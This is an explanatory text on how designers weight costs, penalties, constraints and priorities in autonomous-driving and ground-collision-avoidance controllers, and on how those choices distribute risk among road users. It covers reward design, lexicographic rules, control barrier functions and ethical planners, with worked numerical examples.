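If every term is a penalty, no trip can score above zero. A car that stays parked in the centre of its lane scores zero, so no other policy can beat it. The designer has to make staying parked score worse than driving, usually by rewarding progress. A penalty for each second of delay also works, but it can make crashing score better than waiting, as it did for the blocked car.

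Even with a reward for progress, a large collision penalty can have the same effect during training. Suppose finishing a trip earns 100, a collision costs 1,000 and staying parked earns 0. A fully trained car would crash on one trip in a thousand, but a beginner crashes on one in five:

| Policy | Collision penalty 100 | Collision penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drive like a beginner | 60 | −120 |
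| Drive like a fully trained car | 99.8 | 98.9 |

With either penalty, skilled driving scores best by a wide margin. But at 1,000, the beginner's first attempts score worse than parking, so the learning algorithm may settle on parking and never learn to drive well. Any penalty above 400 creates this risk. The designer can avoid it by starting with a lower penalty and raising it as the car improves.

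A fully trained car can also be too cautious. Suppose the same trip requires entering a busy road where even the best gap carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision. If the collision penalty is above 1 million points, the expected penalty for entering exceeds the 100 points for finishing, so the car waits at the junction forever. This behaviour is optimal for the stated reward, so more training would not change it.

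The penalty for a collision must be large because collisions are rare. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) analyse this problem in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. If a policy crashes with probability p and ordinary trips score between −1 and 1, the penalty must be at least about 1/p to affect the average noticeably. The crashes then add a variance of roughly p × (1/p)² = 1/p. For one crash in a million trips, the penalty is a million and the standard deviation is about 1,000, so estimating the average score to within 0.1 would take around 100 million trips. They therefore take safety out of the learned reward and enforce it separately.

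### Multiplying safety into the score

A designer can also keep safety in the score but prevent other terms from compensating for it. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) do this in *NAVSIM*, a benchmark that scores a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. If either factor is 0, the whole score is 0. The weighted average covers time to collision (TTC, which is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision), progress compared with a reference planner (EP) and comfort (C).

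| Plan | Gates | Weighted average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress, causes a collision | 0 | – | 0 |
| Stays parked on a clear road | 1 | 7/12 | 0.58 |
| 80% progress with harsh braking | 1 | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| 80% progress, smooth | 1 | 11/12 | 0.92 |

Progress and comfort cannot offset a collision, whatever the weights in the average. The parked car also scores higher than the crash, which it would not under the plain product, but still lower than any reasonable trip. Recorded human driving scores about 0.95.

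Even with the gates, a planner that maximises the expected score can choose a trip with a high risk of collision over parking. A smooth trip with collision probability p has an expected score of 0.92 × (1 − p), which is more than the 0.58 for parking until p reaches about 36%. A designer who trains a car on this score would need a much larger difference between the scores for crashing and standing still.

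This score also understates the harm of unnecessary braking. The collision gate counts only collisions where the car is at fault, which excludes being hit from behind, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A plan that stops suddenly for no reason therefore loses points for comfort and progress but not for the rear-end collision it might cause. The false-activation tests in FMVSS 127 address this induced harm.

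### Choosing the driving style after training

All these designs require the weights before training starts. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), at Apple, postpone the choice in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GigaFlow, fills its roads with copies of one policy, which learns by driving among them. The simulator draws reward weights at random for each car and gives them to the policy as an extra input. The policy's action then depends on both the state s and the weights w, and training maximises

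E over w of E[ Σ (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) ]

where r₁ to rₙ are the terms. If one car has a high weight on comfort and another a low one, the same network has to learn to drive gently when it reads the first set of weights and briskly when it reads the second. After training, the designer enters the weights for the style they want. The alert curves for TCAS required a separate optimisation for every value of λ, whereas a single network here covers the whole range.

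Random reward weights also vary the traffic. Each car meets both impatient and timid drivers, so the policy cannot rely on other cars behaving as it would.

The training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Although the policy was trained without human driving data, it beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and one based on Waymo's recordings). In GigaFlow's own simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

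These results cover only planning, because the simulator gives the policy the position of every other road user. A failure like the one in Tempe, where the planner's input did not identify a pedestrian, could not occur in it. Reward conditioning still leaves the designer to choose the weights, but it makes the choice easier because they can try many settings and watch the resulting behaviour without retraining. Rare collisions remain as hard to see in a short trial as before, and weights outside the range used in training may produce behaviour that nobody has checked.

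### How much the exact numbers matter

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue for using fewer reward terms. Their reward is mainly the share of the route that the car completes. Serious violations end the episode, and milder ones multiply the reward by a factor below 1. They compared this reward with a popular one that sums terms for speed, position and heading. When they increased the data in each learning update, which makes large-scale training practical, the car failed to learn from the summed reward but improved with the simpler one.

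A car trained with a simple reward on 300 million samples scored 64 on a demanding set of CARLA routes, far ahead of other learned drivers with more complex rewards. Some of that lead may come from the scale of training, but the simple reward made training at that scale possible, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

A planner's performance may depend more on which terms its cost function includes than on their exact weights. In tests of one planner published in 2025, performance changed little when its developers varied the weights but fell when they removed whole terms. This is plausible because a planner chooses among a limited number of paths. Suppose one path is 2 seconds faster and another gives a cyclist 1 metre more clearance. The planner chooses the path with more clearance whenever the weight per metre is more than twice the weight per second, so ratios of 3 and 30 give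 the same choice. Removing the clearance term is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the planner always chooses the faster path.

The finding comes from a single planner and holds only for the range of weights its developers tried. It also concerns average performance, which the collision weight barely affects when collisions are rare.

### Rewards written by language models

If the choice of terms matters more than their weights, a program that proposes terms could be useful. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe such a program in *Eureka*. A language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. The program trains a policy with each one and measures how well the policy does the task. The language model then receives the best reward function, with a record of how each term changed during training, and writes revised versions.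 The resulting rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) apply a similar loop to driving in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*. In a simple highway simulator with three levels of traffic, cars trained on the generated rewards had a 22% higher average success rate than cars trained on a reward written by experts. In this kind of system, the language model writes the terms and weights, and the success rate determines which reward is kept. The success rate corresponds to the performance weights in the pole-balancing experiment, and the generated reward corresponds to the design weights.

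Selecting a reward by success rate ignores anything the success rate doesn't measure. Suppose success means finishing without a collision. One reward produces a car that succeeds on 96% of runs but brakes to a hard stop for no reason on one run in ten. Another produces a car that succeeds on 95% and almost never stops without reason. The program keeps the first, even though a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance when each car is tested on 100 runs. To select the second car, the designer would have to add unnecessary stops to the selection score and decide how many of them are as bad as one collision.

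## Hard constraints and strict priorities in place of weights

Some designers refuse to decide how many unnecessary interventions are worth one prevented crash. Instead, they rank the requirements, or put a limit on one and optimise another. The US Air Force ranked the requirements for its *automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Auto GCAS) and put avoiding the ground last.

The F-16 fighter carries Auto GCAS because warnings are not enough. A pilot who is disoriented, or who has blacked out in a hard turn, cannot respond to one. The system takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and hands control back. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its requirements in order:

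1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot with unnecessary interventions, which engineers call *nuisances*.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Putting "do no harm" first means that the system does nothing under uncertainty. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions, gives the example of software that switches itself off when it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude from its sensors. It does so because a pull in the wrong direction could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. This ranking treats a crash that the system causes as worse than one it fails to prevent.

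The reason for ranking nuisance prevention above collision avoidance is more practical. F-16 pilots can turn the system off, and the VAIL Project expects them to do so if it keeps interfering. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011) also ranks nuisance prevention above recovering the aircraft.

Suppose a sensitive version would prevent 98% of crashes if every pilot left it on, but half of them switch it off, so it prevents only 49%. If every pilot leaves on a version that waits longer and prevents 90%, even a designer who cared only about crashes would choose that one. To that extent, the ranking is a shortcut for calculating how pilots' behavior affects the number of crashes prevented.

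A version for light aircraft largely met the requirement to protect the aircraft but not the requirement to avoid needless interventions. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.45% of them. They also replayed recorded flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. In 34.05% of these flights, the system would have intervened at least once without need, mostly near airports, where aircraft have to fly low. Hook and colleagues conclude that the system needs more tuning.

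### Setting the nuisance limit with pilots

To find out when an intervention stops being a nuisance, engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and start a recovery when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

The engineers expressed the limit in seconds, while earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Height is a poor measure because an aircraft at 100 metres is two seconds from the ground if it is descending at 50 m/s and half a second away at 200 m/s.

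Lyons and colleagues define the *nuisance budget* as the time between the point when pilots no longer consider a recovery a nuisance and the last point at which the hardest recovery the aircraft can fly would still clear the ground. The system has to start its manoeuvre within that time.

The manoeuvre must also be aggressive, because a gentle, early pull looks unnecessary to a pilot who could have waited and pulled harder. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to their trust in it.

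In flight, the software repeats the following steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a profile of the highest terrain ahead, as Air & Space Forces Magazine describes.
3. If the path clears the profile, it does nothing. If not, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. Once the danger has passed, it returns control to the pilot.

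Light aircraft climb less steeply, so the FAA VAIL Project design also includes climbing turns to the left and right. It does nothing while at least one of the three manoeuvres would still clear the terrain, and it flies the one that stays available longest.

Waiting also reveals whether the pilot needs help. Aviation Today (2018) explains that a pilot who was conscious and oriented would already have reacted. Suppose that in 10,000 steep dives one pilot has blacked out, and that all but one of the other 9,999 start to recover before the nuisance limit. Half of the interventions at the limit would then be necessary, compared with one in 10,000 at the start of the dive.

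In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The F-16 fleet began using it in 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count includes unnecessary recoveries, so both measure success only on the lowest-ranked requirement.

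### Strict priority

Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic order, a lower objective counts only among options that tie on every higher one. Suppose a designer ranks collision probability above delay and tries to get the same choices from a weighted sum:

cost = W × (collision probability) + (delay in seconds)

Suppose plan A takes 60 seconds longer than plan B, but its collision probability is lower by a small amount ε. Strict priority selects A however small ε is. A weighted sum that adds W times the collision probability to the time in seconds selects A only if Wε is more than 60. For a difference of one in a million, W must exceed 60 million, and for one in a billion, 60 billion. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no finite W matches strict priority for every pair of plans.

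A finite weight can enforce a strict priority if the higher objective changes in whole steps and the lower one has a maximum. If a planner counts predicted collisions in whole numbers and delay never exceeds 3,600 seconds, any collision weight above 3,600 ranks plans with fewer collisions first. But the weights grow quickly with the number of levels. If each objective ranges from 0 to 999, every level needs a weight 1,000 times that of the level below. With six levels, the total can reach about 10¹⁸. Standard double-precision numbers hold only about 16 digits, so rounding can erase differences in the lowest objective.

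Taken literally, strict priority would prevent Auto GCAS from ever acting. Every automatic recovery carries some risk of harming the aircraft or annoying the pilot, and doing nothing carries neither risk, so the software would always choose inaction before comparing how well the options avoid the ground. In practice, "do no harm" and "do not impede" work as limits. The system may act if the manoeuvre stays within what the aircraft can withstand and starts within the nuisance budget, and it then does what it can to avoid the ground.

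### Rulebooks

Designers often can't justify ranking every pair of requirements. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi and colleagues (2019) let an automated car's designer leave some pairs unranked. They define a *rulebook* as a set of rules with a partial order, which allows these gaps in the ranking. Each rule assigns a possible trip a number that measures how badly the trip violates it.

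Trip x is at least as good as trip y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If neither trip is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not rank them.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, with a pedestrian standing beside it and a solid line marking the centre of the road. The oncoming lane is empty. The car has three options, none of which causes a collision:

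| Option | Shortfall from 1 m of clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |

Suppose the designer ranks avoiding collisions highest and delay lowest, with the clearance rule and the line rule in between, unranked relative to each other. Squeezing past violates the clearance rule and crossing violates the line rule, so the rulebook ranks neither option above the other. Waiting is better than both because it does worse only on delay, the lowest rule.

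The car therefore waits, and if the van has broken down, it waits forever. A sensible fix is to add a rule against delays of more than 30 seconds and rank it below clearance and above the line rule. The car then crosses the line when it predicts a 60-second wait and stays put when it predicts 20 seconds. Moving all delay above the line rule would also get the car past the van, but the car would then cross a solid line to save one second.

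### Stating a limit and finding the weight

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds limits to the standard model. The designer chooses one expected cost to minimise and caps another:

minimise J₀(policy) subject to J₁(policy) ≤ d

In collision avoidance, J₀ could be the expected number of alerts and J₁ the expected number of conflicts. The usual method turns the limit back into a weight, the *Lagrange multiplier* μ, and minimises J₀ + μ(J₁ − d). The designer doesn't choose μ. After each round, the algorithm updates it:

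μ ← max(0, μ + η(J₁ − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier μ changes. If the policy exceeds the limit, μ rises and conflicts count for more in the next round. If the policy stays under the limit, μ falls, but never below zero.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 encounters that produce 14 conflicts without alerts, and set the limit at 5 conflicts. Here μ is the number of alerts that count as much as one conflict, so it is the inverse of the alert cost λ. With a step size of 1 and a starting value of 0, the updates are:

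| Round | μ | Alerts | Conflicts | Change in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | +9 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 9 | +4 |
| 3 | 13 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The multiplier settles at 13, which corresponds to an alert cost of 1/13, or about 0.077. This is within the range of 0.02 to 0.1 that the designer could have read off the curve.

With a limit of 4 conflicts, no single setting meets the limit exactly. The multiplier rises to about 50 and then oscillates around it. The policy gives 50 alerts and 5 conflicts two thirds of the time, and 200 alerts and 2 conflicts the rest of the time, which averages 100 alerts and 4 conflicts. A multiplier of 50 means that allowing one more conflict would save 50 alerts.

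A learning algorithm usually updates the policy and the multiplier together in small steps instead of solving the whole problem in each round. Developers apply the same idea to safety constraints when they train language models. During training, the policy can break the limit many times before the multiplier is high enough, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a road. The probability of a rare collision is also as hard to estimate as it is with a weighted sum.

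### Compromises that no weights select

Because the multiplier is a weight, this method shares a limitation of all weighted sums. Suppose three designs have these scores, with higher being better:

| Design | Protection | Freedom from interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at every sign of danger | 1 | 0 |
| Never intervenes | 0 | 1 |
| Intervenes selectively | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither of the other two designs dominates the selective one, because each does worse on one of the two scores. But if protection has a weight of w and freedom from interruptions has a weight of 1 − w, the selective design totals 0.4 and the other two total w and 1 − w. One of those two is always at least 0.5, so the selective design never has the highest total.

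If the designer sets a lower limit of 0.3 on freedom from interruptions and then maximises protection, the selective design is the best one left. The limit has to apply to each design separately, because a limit on the average would let the controller alternate between the two extremes and average 0.5 on both scores. That average is better than 0.4, but every flight would have either no protection or constant interruptions. The multiplier update leads to this alternation, so a designer who wants every flight to be tolerable has to enforce the limit some other way.

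### Filtering a controller's commands

*Control barrier functions* enforce a limit at every moment. The designer writes a function b of the state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. A filter then checks each command from the main controller and replaces it, if necessary, with the closest one that satisfies

ḃ + γb ≥ 0

Here ḃ is the rate at which b changes, and γ is a positive number. Far from the boundary, b may fall quickly. As b approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the system can reach the boundary but not cross it.

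The lane-keeping car at the roadworks must stay at least 0.5 m to the left of its lane centre, so b = y − 0.5. The regulator commands a sideways speed of −y, and with γ = 4 the filter allows no sideways speed below −4(y − 0.5). A car that starts 1 m to the left follows the regulator until it is 0.67 m from the centre. The filter then slows it so that it approaches 0.5 m without crossing. The regulator keeps its original weights, and the designer needs no slack penalty.

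Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, apply this method to a simulated F-16. The main controller is now the pilot, and b is the aircraft's height above a buffer 100 metres over the terrain. A pitch command changes the aircraft's vertical acceleration before it changes its height, so the condition includes acceleration too:

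b̈ + k₂ḃ + k₁b ≥ 0

The filter chooses the pitch rate closest to the pilot's command that satisfies this condition. If the pilot's command already satisfies the condition, the filter changes nothing.

The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how late and how hard the filter acts. Suppose the pilot holds a steady descent of 100 m/s over flat ground and the filter can set the vertical acceleration directly:

| k₁ | k₂ | Height above the buffer when the filter first acts | Peak upward acceleration |
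|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 m | 37 m/s² (3.8 g) |
| 4 | 4 | 100 m | 74 m/s² (7.5 g) |

The higher gains produce a recovery closer to the late, aggressive one the test pilots wanted. Altunkaya and Özkol set k₁ to at least 4 and find the gains separately for a range of speeds, pitch angles and bank angles. Their search minimises a weighted sum of three terms, which reward a sustained command, a high peak command and a lowest point close to the buffer. The designer still chooses weights, but they affect only how the aircraft recovers, not whether the filter enforces the buffer.

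A further filter covers "do no harm". It reduces any pitch command that would stall the aircraft or overload it.

The aircraft avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives from random starting conditions. The average lowest height was 100 metres, the same as the buffer. In a separate test, a pilot kept commanding a dive after the first recovery, and the filter's commands switched rapidly on and off.

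Altunkaya and Özkol have only narrow evidence for describing the system as free of nuisance activations. All 850 runs began in a dive over flat ground, and the researchers judged nuisance by how closely the pitch command resembled an ideal late, hard pull. This measures the quality of necessary recoveries. To find out how often the filter would interrupt ordinary flying, they would have to replay real flights, as Hook and colleagues did for light aircraft.

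### Where constraints fail

In the one failed dive, the controller could not satisfy every constraint. The aircraft began at 1,121 metres, moving at 330 m/s, 65 degrees nose-down and banked past 90 degrees. It was falling at roughly 300 m/s, less than four seconds from the ground, and a 9 g pull-up did not save it.

In such a case the designer's ranking decides which limit gives way. Because the overload filter takes priority in this design, the aircraft would hit the ground rather than exceed its load limit. That order makes sense when the aircraft can recover within the limit, but less sense when it would otherwise certainly crash, since a bent airframe is far better than a destroyed one. A controller minimizing a cost function that included both outcomes would exceed the load limit to avoid the crash.

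The Lagrange multiplier method also fails when the limit is impossible to meet. In the alert example, even a system that alerts in all 1,000 encounters has 1.2 conflicts. If the regulator allows no more than 1, the multiplier keeps rising by 0.2 every round. Once it passes 1,000, the system alerts every time and still breaks the limit.

A threshold can also hide a trade-off. Whoever chose 30 seconds over 20 or 60 for the car behind the van decided how much delay justifies crossing a solid line. Similarly, a buffer larger than 100 metres would allow for bigger errors in the terrain map but start every recovery sooner, using up more of the nuisance budget. Neither number shows how much it restricts the other objectives, so a designer should calculate how much they would improve if the limit moved slightly.

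Under strict priority, a tiny gain on a higher objective outweighs any loss on a lower one. A rule that ranks clearance above delay would make a car wait ten minutes to pass a parked van with one extra millimetre of space. If minimizing collision probability ranks first, the car never leaves its parking space, because every trip carries some risk.

Treating small differences as ties seems an obvious remedy, but it can produce preferences that go in a circle. Suppose the designer ignores differences in collision risk of up to 1 in a million and then compares delay:

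| Plan | Collision risk per million trips | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 20 min |
| B | 1.8 | 10 min |
| C | 2.6 | 0 |

A and B tie on risk, so B wins on delay. B and C also tie on risk, so C beats B on delay. But A and C differ by 1.6, so A beats C on risk, and the car has no best plan. Sorting risks into fixed bands (0 to 2 per million, 2 to 4 and so on) removes this cycle, but a plan at 1.99 then outranks one at 2.01 regardless of delay.

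## Weights that decide who bears the risk

A single figure for collision risk doesn't show who would be hit. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic, so part of the cyclist's risk shifts to oncoming drivers. Any cost function that ranks the car's possible paths also determines how road users share the risk, even if its designer only meant to reduce the total.

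Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist beside a queue of slow oncoming traffic. Path A runs midway between the cyclist and the traffic. Path B gives the cyclist so much room that the car cannot hit them. Risk means expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in the table are far higher than on a real road, and they leave out the car's passengers.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Total | Highest individual risk |
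|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The controller chooses B if its cost function minimizes total risk, and A if the function protects whoever is at greatest risk. Better estimates of the risks would not settle which cost function is right.

### Estimating harm to each person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, build both principles into one planner. For each path it considers, the planner estimates every road user's risk as

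R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where the others will move. The harm to person A in a collision with B depends mainly on how much A's speed would change:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

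Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg and are moving at 5 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. A planner that counted only its own passengers' risk would treat this collision as nearly harmless.

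The planner uses only the highest risk along a path, because the collision probabilities at successive moments are not independent. A long stretch close beside a cyclist therefore counts no more than a brief moment at the same risk.

### Total risk, equality and the worst outcome

The planner combines three terms into a risk cost:

w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (average difference in risk between pairs of people) + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ

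Path A has an average risk of 0.02 and a difference of 0 between the two people's risks, while path B has an average of 0.0175 and a difference of 0.035. On these two terms alone, A has the lower cost whenever the equality weight is more than 1/14 of the weight on average risk. The equality term can't be used by itself, because it would assign a lower cost to exposing both people to a risk of 0.05 than to exposing one to 0.02 and the other to 0.01.

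The third term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of prioritising the worst-off. But it depends on the greatest possible harm, whatever its probability, so it doesn't necessarily protect the person with the highest risk. Suppose that on path A the cyclist has a 2.5% chance of a harm of 0.8 and the driver has a 20% chance of a harm of 0.1, so each has a risk of 0.02. On path B, the driver has a 35% chance of the same mild harm, a risk of 0.035. The term favours B because the greatest harm there is 0.1, compared with 0.8 on A, even though the driver's risk on B is higher than either person's risk on A.

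The greatest-harm term is also much larger than the other two, so equal weights on the principles do not give them equal influence. With equal weights and γ = 1, path A has a cost of 0.82 and path B has a cost of 0.15, and most of each figure comes from the greatest harm. The exponent γ is meant to compensate, since a number below 1 shrinks when raised to a higher power.

The planner then adds costs for comfort and progress. Averaging risk over road users keeps the risk cost in the same range in every scene, but it also makes each person's risk count for less against the car's delay on a busy street. For example, a cyclist's risk of 0.02 adds 0.01 to the average when the planner counts two people, but only 0.001 when it counts twenty.

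The planner may choose a path that exceeds its cap on acceptable risk only if every alternative also fails the validity checks, and in that case it ignores comfort and progress. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set values for the cap or the weights, and argue that road users should agree on them.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested this planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recorded traffic and others they built to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

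The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Other people's risk was clearly lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

In the simulated accidents, harm to third parties (all road users other than the automated car) was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Their evidence that the ethical planner redistributes estimated risk is therefore stronger than their evidence that it prevents injuries. The other vehicles' behaviour was also fixed, so they did not react to the car.

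In early 2023 the Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, planned road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Later research has changed where the terms are used and whose risk they cover. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) adds the three principles to the cost for a car that learns to drive, and again compares an ethical mode with a selfish one. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimize risk from any road user's point of view, whereas most risk-based planners account only for danger to the car.

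### Duties as constraints, other aims as costs

Some designers object to putting a duty not to hit people into the same sum as comfort. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, to the cost function of an optimisation problem, and deontology, which holds that some duties bind whatever the results, to its constraints. They write collision avoidance as a constraint and smooth steering as a cost. They argue that weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a steering change would obscure the real priority and could make the optimisation numerically unstable.

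When no path satisfies every constraint, slack penalties decide which one gives way. Gerdes and Thornton propose this order:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless this conflicts with the first rule.
3. Do not collide with any other object, unless this conflicts with the first two.

The rules refer to collisions because a car can recognize a cyclist more reliably than it can predict an injury. They also avoid a perverse result that the researcher Noah Goodall pointed out, in which a car that minimizes harm aims for a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive.

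The drawback is that the order ignores severity. If a designer applied it to collision probabilities as a strict priority, the car would take path B even with a 0.5 risk to the driver, because B eliminates the cyclist's risk. Gerdes and Thornton accept that such rules will sometimes produce a worse outcome overall, and suggest that society might tolerate this in return for clear priorities.

A controller can treat traffic law as a cost, since human drivers routinely weigh the law against other aims. In one set of simulations, a car meets an obstacle blocking its lane. With hard constraints on the lane boundaries, the car stops and becomes part of the obstruction. With a low cost for crossing the centre line, it passes on the left when there is no oncoming traffic. If passing on the left would be too dangerous, it can use the shoulder.

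In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested the approach on a real vehicle, which steered past an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. She also tested speed control at a pedestrian crossing on a closed course. The controller used the cost-to-go recursion to choose its acceleration based on the probability that a pedestrian was crossing. The experiments show that a car can run these methods in real time, but they can't show which weights are right.

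Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including Gerdes, 2022) would let a car break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, not to avoid delay. A car could still pass a double-parked van where the law allows drivers to cross the line to avoid an obstruction.

### Whether to steer into someone

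Suppose a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop. Braking in lane would expose the pedestrian to an expected harm of 0.6, while swerving would spare the pedestrian but expose a cyclist in the next lane to an expected harm of 0.4. A controller that minimizes total expected harm would swerve. If the designer multiplies the harm from steering into someone by a factor k, as is done for induced conflicts in aviation, the car stays in its lane when k exceeds 1.5.

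The philosophical case for k above 1 rests on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem*, Bob has a snake bite and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late. Most people think Bob may drive on in the second version but may not push the boulder in the first, although in both Victor dies if Bob gets to hospital in time and Bob dies if he doesn't. Woollard explains this by arguing that doing harm intrudes on what belongs to another person, including that person's body.

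This doesn't carry over easily to a car. The objection in University of Colorado course notes on driverless cars is that the car is arguably about to do harm whichever way it goes. Evaluators of TCAS could compare each encounter with the same flight without the system, but an automated car that is already driving has no such neutral course, because holding its lane at speed is also an action. Woollard herself thinks it is unsettled how the distinction applies to driverless cars. She thinks the answer depends on how people come to understand the cars' behaviour, what kinds of cars manufacturers build, and what conditions society sets for putting them on the road.

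A better argument for staying in lane doesn't need the distinction. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve if this would impose risks on others, even if it would be right to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. He appeals to how law and morality divide responsibilities, and to the importance of safe spaces. If cars follow this rule, a cyclist in a cycle lane or a pedestrian on the pavement can count on them not to enter that space to resolve somebody else's emergency.

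Taken literally, Lawlor's condition would forbid almost any swerve, because nearly all of them put some small risk on somebody. D'Amato and colleagues propose a more workable version, in which the car owes each road user a duty of care and may not breach it to help another person or society as a whole. They define the duty as a minimum distance that depends on speed, road conditions and the type of road user. A swerve that keeps this distance from a cyclist does not breach the duty, even if it slightly raises the cyclist's risk. The designer still has to choose the distance, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that setting it too large could rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have worked.

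The responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has a similar effect. It discounts a person's risk by a fraction r if that person helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The pedestrian's risk of 0.6 becomes 0.6 × (1 − r), so if only total risk counts, the car stays in its lane once r exceeds one third. This is the same as setting k to 1/(1 − r). The discount may discourage people from stepping out just because they know the car will stop. But a planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running from an attacker, and the 2,000 scenarios did not test the term.

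### The German commission's rules

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by Germany's federal transport minister, sets out twenty rules. They require a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. They forbid choosing between people by age, gender or physical condition, or offsetting victims against one another. They also bar people who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who do not. The commission concluded that no one can program genuine choices between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

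Yet under the commission's rules, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but only if it reduces the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

Paths A and B show how demanding that condition is. If everyone cycled and drove equally often, each person's average risk would be 0.0175 under B and 0.02 under A, so everyone would be better off with B. But someone who only drives faces a risk of 0.035 under B instead of 0.02. A weight that lowers the total risk by repeatedly putting more of it on the same group fails the commission's test, even though it never targets a particular individual.

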